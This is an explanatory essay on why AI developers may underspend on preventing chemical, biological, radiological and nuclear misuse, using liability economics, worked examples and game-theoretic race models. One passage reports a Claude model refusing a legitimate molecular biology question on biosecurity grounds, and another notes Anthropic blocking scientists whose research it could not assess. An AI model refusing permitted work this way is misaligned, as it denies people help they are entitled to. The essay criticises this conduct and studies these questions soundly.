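# Why AI developers may spend too little on preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and what could correct it

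## The claim, and what it takes to test it

CBRN misuse is the use of an AI system to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers, the companies that train and release general-purpose AI models, can make such misuse less likely by testing models for dangerous knowledge, blocking certain requests, checking who their customers are and guarding models against theft. These measures cost money, and most of the people they protect will never buy anything from the developer. Some economists and lawyers therefore suspect that developers spend less on prevention than society should want. The remedies they propose include stricter liability, compulsory insurance, mandatory testing, subsidies and taxes.

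### Who pays and who gains

Suppose a developer sells subscriptions to a model, and millions of people use it for ordinary work. Both sides gain, since each customer gets something worth at least the price. One customer wants to build a weapon, and the model gives him help that he could not easily have found elsewhere. The developer earns the same subscription fee from him as from anyone else. When he uses the weapon, he harms strangers who had no part in the sale, and hospitals and governments pay to care for them. The developer loses only what courts and regulators later impose on it and the business of customers who leave.

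Now suppose the developer had paid for a system that recognised and stopped his requests. The developer would bear the cost, and some honest customers would get slower answers or mistaken refusals. The strangers would stay healthy, but they would never learn that the system had protected them, and nobody could charge them for it.

Real cases are less clear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a user asked for help writing a grant application for research that would have enhanced the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry and which causes severe pain and fever. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026) also describes this case. Such research could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.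 Anthropic's systems blocked the request, and the company paid for the detection. If the applicant was honest, he lost some help. If he was not, the block protected people, but nobody can identify them.

Economists call the strangers' loss a negative externality, meaning a loss from an activity that falls on people who take no part in it and that the activity's price does not reflect. The standard for developers is socially optimal prevention, the level of spending at which one more dollar of prevention avoids one dollar of expected harm to everyone. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a safeguard costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss *H* by Δ*p*, society gains from it when Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *c*. A developer that cares only about money and will bear only a share *s* of the loss buys the safeguard when *s* × Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *c*.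 Suppose a $1 million safeguard lowers the probability of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 50,000. It avoids $2 million of expected harm, but a developer that expects to bear a tenth of the loss would save only $200,000 of that, so it does not buy the safeguard.

How much a safeguard lowers the probability depends partly on uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with the AI system than with other available tools. The comparison matters because much of the relevant science is already public. Anthropic argues that a good enough model could help in real time when someone gets stuck, which a website cannot do, and could supply practical knowledge that nobody has written down. If a rival's model gives the same help, uplift is smaller, and blocking that help in one product prevents much less harm.

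Findings about biological weapons apply only partly to chemical, nuclear and radiological ones. Biological agents dominate the debate because some of them spread from person to person. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in May 2025 that most other things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions. Chemical agents do not spread in that way, which limits the harm from one attack. Nuclear and radiological weapons need materials that governments control, so advice alone helps a would-be builder less. Research on AI misuse also focuses most on biology and least on nuclear and radiological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, has a chapter on biological and chemical risks but none on the other two, and it notes that evaluators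 have paid less attention to chemistry than to biology.

### What prevention spending buys

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse less likely. Developers can pay for safeguards at every stage from training to sale, but many safeguards stop working if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it run.

| What the money buys | What it does | Main costs | After an open-weight release |
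|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Show how much help a model could give with a weapon | Experts, computing time, trials with volunteers | Useful only if done beforehand |
| Data filtering | Keeps hazardous material out of the training data | Labour, and perhaps some useful scientific skill | Remains in effect, and is harder to undo than later measures |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline harmful requests | Staff, computing time, mistaken refusals | Users can remove it |
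| Blocking classifiers | Scan requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones | Computing time, mistaken refusals | The developer cannot enforce them |
| Customer checks | Establish who is asking | Staff, and customers who give up | The developer cannot make them |
| Monitoring staff | Investigate suspicious accounts and close them | Salaries | Staff cannot see private use |
| Security of model weights | Protects the parameters from theft | Hardware, buildings, personnel | Serves no purpose |

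The prices vary a good deal. Anthropic paid $25,000 to a researcher who found a way to defeat all of one model's safeguards at once, according to TIME, whereas Bengio and colleagues judge that closing the present gaps in the security of model weights would take substantial investment. They add that some of the work, such as securing hardware supply chains, would probably take years. Customer checks are uneven even at a developer that makes them. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its checks differ depending on the channel customers use to access its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

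The cost of prevention also includes delay and lost sales. A developer that holds a model back for further tests gives up revenue and may permanently lose customers to a rival that did not wait. Each mistaken refusal also gives a paying customer a reason to leave. These losses affect how much misuse a developer tries to block. In 2025 Anthropic tried to keep its new classifiers from obstructing legitimate users, because a less helpful model would have been less competitive. Kaplan told TIME that the company was targeting the most pernicious misuses and was not trying to block every biological weapon that might kill people without causing a pandemic. That choice alone does not show whether Anthropic was underspending or had judged well how many legitimate requests a wider filter would block.

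An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so its developer can no longer monitor use or enforce safeguards. The release is irreversible because users keep their copies. A developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for everyone, but each user of a downloaded model decides whether to accept the fix. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely on work done before release, which means tests and, above all, data filtering. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as up to ten times more effective than later defences at preventing harmful retraining. Open weights also let poorer laboratories adapt the models, outsiders inspect them, and hospitals run them without sending patient data to another company. But they reduce the protection that other developers' spending on safeguards provides. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than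 a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If a closed developer blocks a dangerous capability, the block may therefore protect the public for about that long, unless open-weight developers take measures of their own.

### The claim at its strongest

Bengio and colleagues identify market failure as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk. They write that markets may create "a mismatch between company incentives and socially optimal levels of AI risk mitigation". Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on third parties. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. Governments may face the same choice between safety and speed if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. Liability is also uncertain, because responsibility is spread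 across model developers, application builders and users.

Their example is intimate imagery made without consent, but weapons fit the description better in nearly every respect. The victims could be numerous and scattered. Months might pass between the model's help and the attack, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used, or whether he had used one. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that helps terrorists build a bioweapon, a risk that developers create but do not bear. He regards this gap in incentives as the core policy problem of advanced AI.

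The combined argument is strong. Nearly all of the harm falls on outsiders. The worst of it would exceed what any developer could pay, so even a flawless court could not make the developer bear it in full (lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof). Outsiders can seldom tell how good a developer's safeguards are, which makes care hard to reward, and rivals profit from any delay. A developer that cares only about profit will therefore stop spending on safeguards when another dollar would still prevent well over a dollar of expected harm. A developer with better motives may lose the market to one that cares only about profit.

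This is still reasoning about incentives. Bengio and colleagues say that markets "may" produce the mismatch, and neither they nor Weil measure it.

### Three questions

Measurement means putting values on the terms of the inequality above, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Testing the claim requires estimating how much harm more prevention could avoid. Even a terrible risk doesn't justify spending on safeguards if no available safeguard would reduce it. Researchers can study this using forecasts, the record of past attacks, and uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only other tools. A realistic trial of weapon-making could breach national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, so researchers set harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, as Bengio and colleagues explain. Someone then has to judge how well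 success at the harmless tasks predicts success at the dangerous ones.

Evidence on how much of that harm the developer would bear comes from statutes and court decisions, insurance policies, company accounts and the fate of firms in other industries after a disaster. Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, gives some idea of the scale. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged people could sue it over harm caused by its models. According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. If a court valued each death at only $1 million, damages for a million deaths would come to $1 trillion, more than seven times those holdings. The owners could lose more than the cash, since investors expect the whole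 company to be worth over $1 trillion, but even that would barely cover the damages. If an attack killed a hundred people, the damages would be $100 million, which Anthropic could easily pay. The share of the harm that a developer bears is therefore probably smallest in the largest disasters.

Developers' safety policies, the documents they publish with each model, filings to investors and tests by outsiders all offer some evidence of how much they spend on preventing misuse, but none gives a reliable total. Accounts do not list delay and lost sales as expenses, and some measures have several purposes. A developer would protect its model weights from theft even if it did not care about harm to others, because the weights are its most valuable property. Published policy can also differ from practice. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' chats for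 eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Answering only one of the questions proves little. A developer that bears a hundredth of the harm may still spend enough if the avoidable harm is small, and one that spends billions may still spend too little.

### Reasons to think that developers take enough care

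The rival view is that the share *s* is larger than the strong claim allows. Bengio and colleagues themselves write that developers face reputational, legal and commercial constraints that thieves of a model would not. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious incident could damage its reputation and bring stricter regulation, even if another company's model caused the harm. Companies list even remote dangers in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of what managers fear. It also complicates the rival view, because if one developer's accident harms the reputation of all, each has a reason to be careful but bears only part of the damage that its own carelessness does to the industry.

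Developers can also restrict themselves. Anthropic's policy since 2023 had been to hold back certain models until it had adequate safeguards, and the company argued that this gave it a commercial reason to build the safeguards in time, since it would otherwise lose customers. TIME pointed out that the company could change the policy at will and was the only judge of whether it complied. Some developers have also offered money for work outside their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a British AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100 million from the government, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research as well as prevent misuse, so only part of that sum counts as prevention. Still, a developer that sought only profit, as the inequality assumes, would need some other motive to offer the money, perhaps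 goodwill or the hope of milder regulation.

Caution can also harm outsiders. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists when it could not tell whether their research was legitimate. If some of them were working on vaccines, that choice harms future patients, who have no part in the sale, just like an attacker's victims. Weil accepts that AI development may benefit outsiders, but argues that governments should subsidise those benefits directly. Letting developers pass their risks on to others would, in his view, be a badly aimed subsidy.

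*Asking open models about molecular biology*, a researcher's 2026 post on the blog bede.im, describes a small test that produced a mistaken refusal. The researcher asked two Claude models and four open-weight models a colleague's question about a method of preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five models answered. The colleague, a molecular biologist, gave the best open-weight answers 85%, and one of those answers cost five cents. The refusal lost a customer's goodwill and protected nobody, but a single question with a single grader can't show how often this happens.

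A developer can be too cautious and still spend too little on prevention. A crude filter that blocks vaccine research along with weapons work is cheaper to build than a precise one, which needs expert reviewers and a way for laboratories to prove who they are. A developer trying to save money may well choose the crude filter and leave researchers to deal with the mistaken refusals, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of high spending.

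## Economic theory: what one firm will spend

The share *s* of a loss that a developer expects to bear depends on whether a court will make it pay and on how much it owns. Economists study both with a model of accidents in which a firm weighs the cost of care against the damages it may have to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how injurers behave when damages could exceed their assets.

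### Society's costs and the firm's costs

Let *x* be the amount that a firm spends on care in a year, *p*(*x*) the chance of a disaster in that year, and *L* the harm that the disaster would do. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of spending is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

Shavell assumes that each extra dollar of care lowers the risk, but by less than the one before. The total is therefore lowest at socially optimal prevention, where −*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1. Here *p*′(*x*) is the change in risk from one more dollar.

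A firm that cares only about money minimises a different sum:

*x* + *q* · *p*(*x*) · min(*L*, *A*).

Here *q* is the chance that a court holds the firm liable after a disaster, *A* is the value of the firm's assets, and min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $30,000 treats a potential liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

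Shavell's model includes the limit on assets but has no *q*. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate injurers who are not caught from injurers who cannot pay, which earlier writers had tended to treat as one problem. If courts catch a firm one time in five, they can restore its incentive to take care by awarding five times the harm, as long as the firm can pay. But higher damages have no effect on a firm that would already lose all its assets.

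The firm's stake, *S* = *q* × min(*L*, *A*), is the amount it expects to lose if a disaster happens. The share *s* is *S* divided by *L*. The firm's costs are lowest where −*p*′(*x*)*S* = 1, which means the last dollar spent on care saves it exactly a dollar. If *S* falls, that last dollar saves less than a dollar, so the firm cuts its least effective measures until the last remaining dollar again saves a dollar. Differentiating the condition gives *dx*/*dS* = −*p*′(*x*) / (*S* · *p*″(*x*)), which is positive because *p*′ is negative and *p*″, the rate at which the returns to care diminish, is positive.

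A fall in *q* therefore reduces spending. A fall in *A* does so only when *A* is below *L*, because extra wealth gives a firm that can already pay in full no further reason to take care. If even the first dollar of care would save the firm less than a dollar, it spends nothing. Shavell proves that injurers with very few assets take no care, and that above a certain level of wealth their care rises with their assets.

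### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. The yearly risk of one is 1% if the firm spends nothing on care, 0.5% if it spends $100 million, 0.2% at $1 billion and 0.1% at $5 billion. Each cell of the table shows the cost of care plus the expected loss, in billions of dollars, and bold type marks the lowest total in each column.

| Spending on care | Yearly risk | Society | Firm with $50 billion, certain liability | Firm with $50 billion, liable one time in five | Firm with $1 trillion, liable one time in five |
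|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.1 = **0.1** | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 | 0.1 + 0.25 = **0.35** | 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.1 + 1 = **1.1** |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1 + 2 = **3** | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 0.05 = 5.05 | 5 + 0.01 = 5.01 | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 |

Society does best when a firm spends $1 billion on prevention. Spending $5 billion would cost another $4 billion and avoid only $1 billion more in expected harm. A firm with $50 billion of assets that is certain to be held liable spends $100 million, because raising that to $1 billion would cost it another $900 million and cut its expected liability by $150 million. If courts would hold that firm liable only one time in five, it spends nothing. A firm worth $1 trillion could pay for the whole disaster, but with the same one-in-five chance of liability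 it spends $100 million.

With these risks, a firm spends nothing if its stake is below $20 billion, $100 million if its stake is between $20 billion and $300 billion, and $1 billion if its stake is higher. Stopping at $100 million leaves society $2.1 billion a year worse off than the best choice would, and spending nothing leaves it $7 billion worse off.

Shavell also separates how carefully a firm acts from whether it should take up the activity at all. An electric utility with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage because it cannot lose more than its assets. A developer makes a similar decision when it releases a model. In the example, the $50 billion firm that is certain to be held liable expects to pay $350 million a year for care and damages. It would release the model for any yearly profit above that, although the true cost at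 its level of care is $5.1 billion.

The shortfall also depends on the liability rule. The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If courts set reasonable care at $1 billion, the trillion-dollar firm can spend that much and owe nothing, or spend $100 million and face a total cost of $1.1 billion. It therefore spends the $1 billion, which is the socially best level. The $50 billion firm still chooses to be careless, because that costs it at most $350 million. Shavell concludes that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence, because enough care removes liability instead of making it less likely. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, also finds that the two rules give different incentives when an injurer can't pay in full. The advantage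 of negligence depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is, which is hard when the safeguards are new and experts disagree.

Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth, but developers pay for care with money. This could make a firm more careful, because if a disaster bankrupts it, victims can't claim the money it has already spent on safeguards. The firm would have lost that money anyway, so it in effect gets its safeguards at a discount. The economist Randolph Beard first made this argument. Trout (2025) describes it in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and notes that the effect shrinks as disasters become less likely. With a yearly risk of 1%, the discount is at most one cent on the dollar, too little to change any choice in the table.

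### How much a developer could lose

A real developer's assets can change quickly. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025 and $131.7 billion six months later. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that people familiar with the share sale expect it to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

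The cash is too low a figure for *A*, and the share value is too high. The share value is largely a forecast of future profits, which would fall if the company's model had helped to kill a great many people. Victims could not collect $1 trillion by selling shares that the disaster had made nearly worthless. A firm can also deliberately lower *A*, for example by borrowing heavily against its property or by moving a risky activity into a subsidiary that owns little. Insurance could raise the sum available to victims, but the company warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

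Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem for the largest developers, although he had earlier argued that they were the main distortion in the industry. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion liability was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought it could quite plausibly bankrupt several start-ups, and he considered Anthropic a borderline case because it might have raised more money. Anthropic now has enough cash and short-term investments to cover $20 billion six times.

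Trout chose $20 billion because it was roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, but it is only a fiftieth of the harm in the example. His finding is therefore weak evidence about the largest disasters, where limited assets matter most. He also expects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident, and he concludes that stronger forces drive their behavior. But a firm that followed the formula exactly might not react either. In the example, the $50 billion firm would still spend $100 million if it had another $80 billion.

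### When a criminal comes between the firm and the victim

In Shavell's model, the injurer causes the accident himself, but in CBRN misuse a criminal decides to attack and the developer's AI only helps him. Courts may regard his decision as the real cause and excuse the developer, which lowers *q*. Holding only the criminal liable would not solve the incentive problem, because he probably owns little, and if he expects to die or go to prison, damages will not stop him. The developer has far more money and can refuse to help him.

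Laboratories, suppliers of materials and governments can also prevent attacks, and some of them may do it more cheaply than developers can. Trout sees a growing consensus among scholars that developers can usually avoid losses at lower cost than users can. However, most of that scholarship concerns accidents, in which the user does not want the harm.

Even a court willing to blame a developer needs evidence, and *q* is the product of several chances. Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of discovering that an attacker used AI, an 80% chance of then identifying the model, and a 50% chance of persuading a court that its developer should pay. Then *q* is one in five, the figure in the example, even though no single step is especially unlikely to succeed. The attacker may have deleted his copy of the conversation, and if he used an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer never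 had a copy.

Monitoring customers may reduce misuse but also create evidence that makes the developer liable. Suppose the firm with $50 billion already spends $100 million, faces a yearly risk of 0.5%, and would be held liable one time in five. Its expected damages are $50 million a year. New monitoring would reduce the risk to 0.4%, but its records would raise the chance of liability to one in two. Expected damages would double to $100 million a year, even though the monitoring would reduce expected harm to society by $1 billion. A firm that considered only its expected damages would refuse the monitoring even if it were free. Courts could weaken this incentive by treating the absence of records as carelessness.

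An attacker may also have used several models. If he needed something different from each of four developers, any one of them could have stopped him by blocking his requests. But if a court divided the $1 trillion equally, each would be liable for $250 billion, which in the example would justify spending only $100 million on care. Each might also hope that one of the others would stop him.

When rival models are as capable and less guarded, a developer can have a stronger financial reason to block misuse than the public benefit justifies. A safeguard that halves the risk of an attack with one firm's model, from 1% to 0.5%, greatly reduces that firm's expected damages. Suppose four in five of the attackers it stops then succeed with a rival's model. Society's risk falls by only 0.1 percentage points, so the safeguard avoids $1 billion of expected harm instead of $5 billion. The rest of the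 reduction in the firm's expected damages comes from shifting liability to a competitor.

### Rescue, short horizons and optimism

A firm that thinks the government will rescue it expects to lose less in a disaster, so it has less reason to spend on preventing one. Economists call this charity hazard. According to Trout, it arises only if the disaster is big enough to force an emergency response and officials believe that the economy or national security depends on the industry. He thinks CBRN attacks with AI could meet the first condition, and that American administrations of both parties have moved towards meeting the second. The help could be a bailout, cheap loans, government contracts or emergency services whose cost the firm never repays.

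In the example, a firm worth $1 trillion that faces certain liability chooses $1 billion of care. If it expects the government to absorb 80% of its loss, its stake falls to $200 billion and it chooses $100 million. But if the government keeps the company running while its shareholders lose everything, the owners still have a strong reason to avoid the disaster. The government can also pay victims first and recover the money from the company later. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, in Trout's brief reading, the companies relied on government emergency services but received little lasting charity. He adds that a disaster could provoke harsh regulation instead of a rescue, so a developer can't count on help. He offers no direct evidence that developers' managers expect a rescue.

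Managers may also plan less far ahead than the company's owners would want, because they often hold a post for only a few years and investors judge them on quarterly results. A safeguard might cost $1 billion once and reduce the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points for twenty years. For a firm with $100 billion at stake, that would reduce expected losses by $100 million a year, or $2 billion in total, ignoring interest. A manager who expects to leave after four years would count only $400 million of that and reject the safeguard. Anthropic's founders may be less exposed to this pressure, since thezvi reads the company's prospectus as letting them run it more or less indefinitely through a special class of share.

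People also misjudge rare events. Trout summarises psychological research which finds that people either treat very small probabilities as zero or greatly exaggerate them, and that they judge an event more likely if they can easily recall an example. Studies of managers find similar errors. Trout expects older firms in industries that have already had disasters to handle such risks better, but no AI developer has yet had a disaster of this kind.

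A firm's spending depends on how large it believes the risks are. If the trillion-dollar firm with certain liability thinks every risk in the table is a tenth of its true size, it behaves as though it had $100 billion at stake and spends $100 million. Errors in the other direction are just as possible. The $50 billion firm with certain liability would choose the socially best $1 billion if it overestimated the risks tenfold. Public statements by the heads of AI companies do not suggest that they treat the danger as zero. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10% to 25% chance that very advanced AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. That estimate covers far more than weapons, and someone can believe the industry is dangerous while trusting his own company's safeguards too much.

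### Future profits and motives other than money

Shavell's model counts what a firm owns today. A firm that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits, which gives it more reason to take care. If the $50 billion firm also expects $300 billion in future profits and would certainly be held liable, it has $350 billion to lose and chooses to spend $1 billion on precautions. A listed company's share price already includes expected future profits, so adding them would count them twice. Customers may also leave before a court rules, so a firm can lose those profits even if it wins the lawsuit.

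The prospect of losing business can make a firm too careful about small disasters. Suppose an attack would do $100 million of harm but cost the developer $10 billion in lost business. If the yearly risk were 1%, the firm would pay up to $101 million a year to remove it. Society would save only $1 million a year in expected harm, because much of the lost business would go to rivals. A developer could therefore spend too much on preventing small, highly visible misuse and still spend too little on preventing a catastrophe whose damage would exceed its assets.

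A firm's wish to survive can also lead it to take less care. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because of an accident or poor profits. The firm may take more care than a fully solvent firm would if accidents are the main threat. But if poor profits are the main threat, it may take even less care than its limited assets alone would predict, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. In 2025 Trout placed AI start-ups in the second group, since they were losing money quickly and had to keep up in a race for customers. That description now fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Mint reports that Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's losses deepened.

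Founders may also care about strangers for their own sake. The model can include this by having the firm count each dollar of harm that it will not pay for as *w* dollars. The $50 billion firm that faces liability one time in five has only $10 billion at stake. If it values strangers' losses at just over one cent on the dollar, it goes from spending nothing to spending $100 million, which buys the cheap safeguards. To spend the socially best $1 billion, which also buys the expensive ones, it has to value those losses at about 29 cents on the dollar.

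Such motives can affect spending only if the people who hold them control the budget. According to a post by thezvi, Anthropic's founders have that control, and they and the employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. thezvi also writes that the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety.

Good intentions may also lead a founder to release a model too soon. A founder who believes his company will use advanced AI more wisely than its rivals may see delay as a danger to humanity. Trout also points to the unilateralist's curse, in which several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, so the step happens if just one of them misjudges it. If five founders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases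 such a model.

### Why the model gives no figure for the shortfall

Trout reports strong evidence from economic studies of environmental damage that firms unable to pay for a disaster take less care to prevent one. He does not try to measure such distortions in AI, and the size of any shortfall in spending on prevention also depends on how much risk each additional dollar removes.

Suppose, in the example, that spending more than $100 million did not reduce the risk below 0.5%. Spending $100 million would then be best for society, and the $50 billion firm with certain liability would already spend that much, although it could pay for only a twentieth of the harm. If spending $1 billion instead reduced the risk to 0.01%, the firm, with the same assets and liability, would still spend $100 million, leaving society $4 billion a year worse off than if it spent $1 billion.

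## Models of competition between developers

Besides the cost of a safeguard and the damages it might owe, a developer with rivals has to consider that customers who dislike the safeguard can go to a competitor, and so can an attacker whom the developer refuses. Most formal models of AI competition describe races to build powerful systems, so applying them to CBRN misuse takes care.

### One decision for two firms

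Suppose developers A and B sell equally capable models, and each decides whether to run a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons. The numbers are again invented. Each firm would earn $1 billion a year before classifier costs and liability, and the classifier costs $200 million a year to run. The classifier also blocks some legitimate requests, so if only one firm runs it, customers worth $300 million in yearly profit move to the other. A model without a classifier adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of an attack that causes $1 trillion in damage. That is $1 billion in expected harm a year, of which the model's developer expects to pay $300 million in liability. The table shows yearly profits in millions of dollars.

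| | B runs the classifier | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A runs the classifier** | A 800, B 800 | A 500, B 1,000 |
| **A drops it** | A 1,000, B 500 | A 700, B 700 |

Dropping the classifier earns A $200 million more whatever B does, so economists call it A's dominant choice. B faces the same figures, so it drops the classifier too. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because these choices leave each firm with $700 million, when each would have earned $800 million if both had kept the classifier.

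Let *k* be the cost of the classifier ($200 million), *m* the profit that shifts from a firm with the classifier to a rival without it ($300 million), and *h* the loss a firm expects to bear from leaving its own model without one. If *h* is less than *k* + *m*, each firm does better by dropping the classifier, whatever its rival does. But both firms are better off keeping it than both dropping it only if *h* is greater than *k*. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma only when *h* is between $200 million and $500 million.

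Outside that range, developers make the same choice with or without competition. If each developer bore only a tenth of the harm from its own model, *h* would be $100 million, and both would drop the classifier even if their customers had nowhere else to go. Each would earn $900 million without classifiers and $800 million with them, so neither would want a rule requiring them. A rule would still benefit society, because two classifiers cost $400 million and avoid $2 billion of expected harm. If each developer bore all the harm from its own model, *h* would be $1 billion, and both would run the classifier despite the competition. This agrees with the simplest economic models of harm to outsiders. Trout reports that in those models, competition does not push care below the efficient level as long as liability works.

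In the table, if an enforceable rule required both firms to keep the classifier, each would earn $100 million more than if both dropped it. A promise to keep it would not be enough, because either firm could gain $200 million a year by breaking it. The expected penalty must exceed that gain, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must be more than $400 million.

Two firms that compete year after year might both keep their classifiers without the threat of a fine. Suppose A would permanently drop its classifier as soon as it saw that B had done so. B would gain $200 million in the year it dropped its classifier and lose $100 million in every later year, so by the third later year it would be worse off overall, ignoring interest. But if B could hide the change, it would gain another $200 million for each year that A failed to notice.

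### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but that competition gives them a reason to hurry. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond to payoffs in the table. Cooperation is more likely if firms gain a lot when all are careful (a payoff above 800), if a careful firm loses little when its rival is not careful (above 500), if a firm gains little by exploiting a careful rival (below 1,000), and if all firms lose heavily when none is careful (below 700).

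Trust, the remaining condition, would not help with the payoffs in the table, because A would drop its classifier even if it were certain that B would keep one. Trust matters when each firm wants to do what the other does. Suppose regulators and journalists would single out the only developer without a classifier, costing it $250 million. A firm that dropped its classifier while the other kept one would then make $750 million, less than the $800 million it would make by keeping it. If it kept its classifier while the other firm dropped one, it would still make only $500 million, compared with $700 million if both dropped them. Each firm would therefore run a classifier if it expected the other to, and would drop it otherwise.

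Askell and colleagues assume that being first to market gives at least a moderate advantage, but they accept that it may not. A later entrant can use the leader's research and learn more about customers and regulators before committing, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If so, a developer loses less by delaying a release for safety tests. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, in order to study a bad case. They do not find this assumption plausible, and they warn that describing companies this way can make the description come true.

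### Races with many teams

In a race, a team can trade safety directly for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

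If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so expects to lose less from making its own victory dangerous.

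Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind risks losing if it is very cautious. Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. With five teams that have no knowledge of capabilities, halving the enmity *e* lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

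Adding teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 10 and *e* at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The teams in this model bear the full harm of a disaster, yet they still neglect safety. Real developers would bear only part of the harm from CBRN misuse, so racing would add to the shortfall in safety spending that limited liability already causes. But the race in the model has a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas someone building a weapon could use the second-best or even the fifth-best AI system.

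### Later models and experiments

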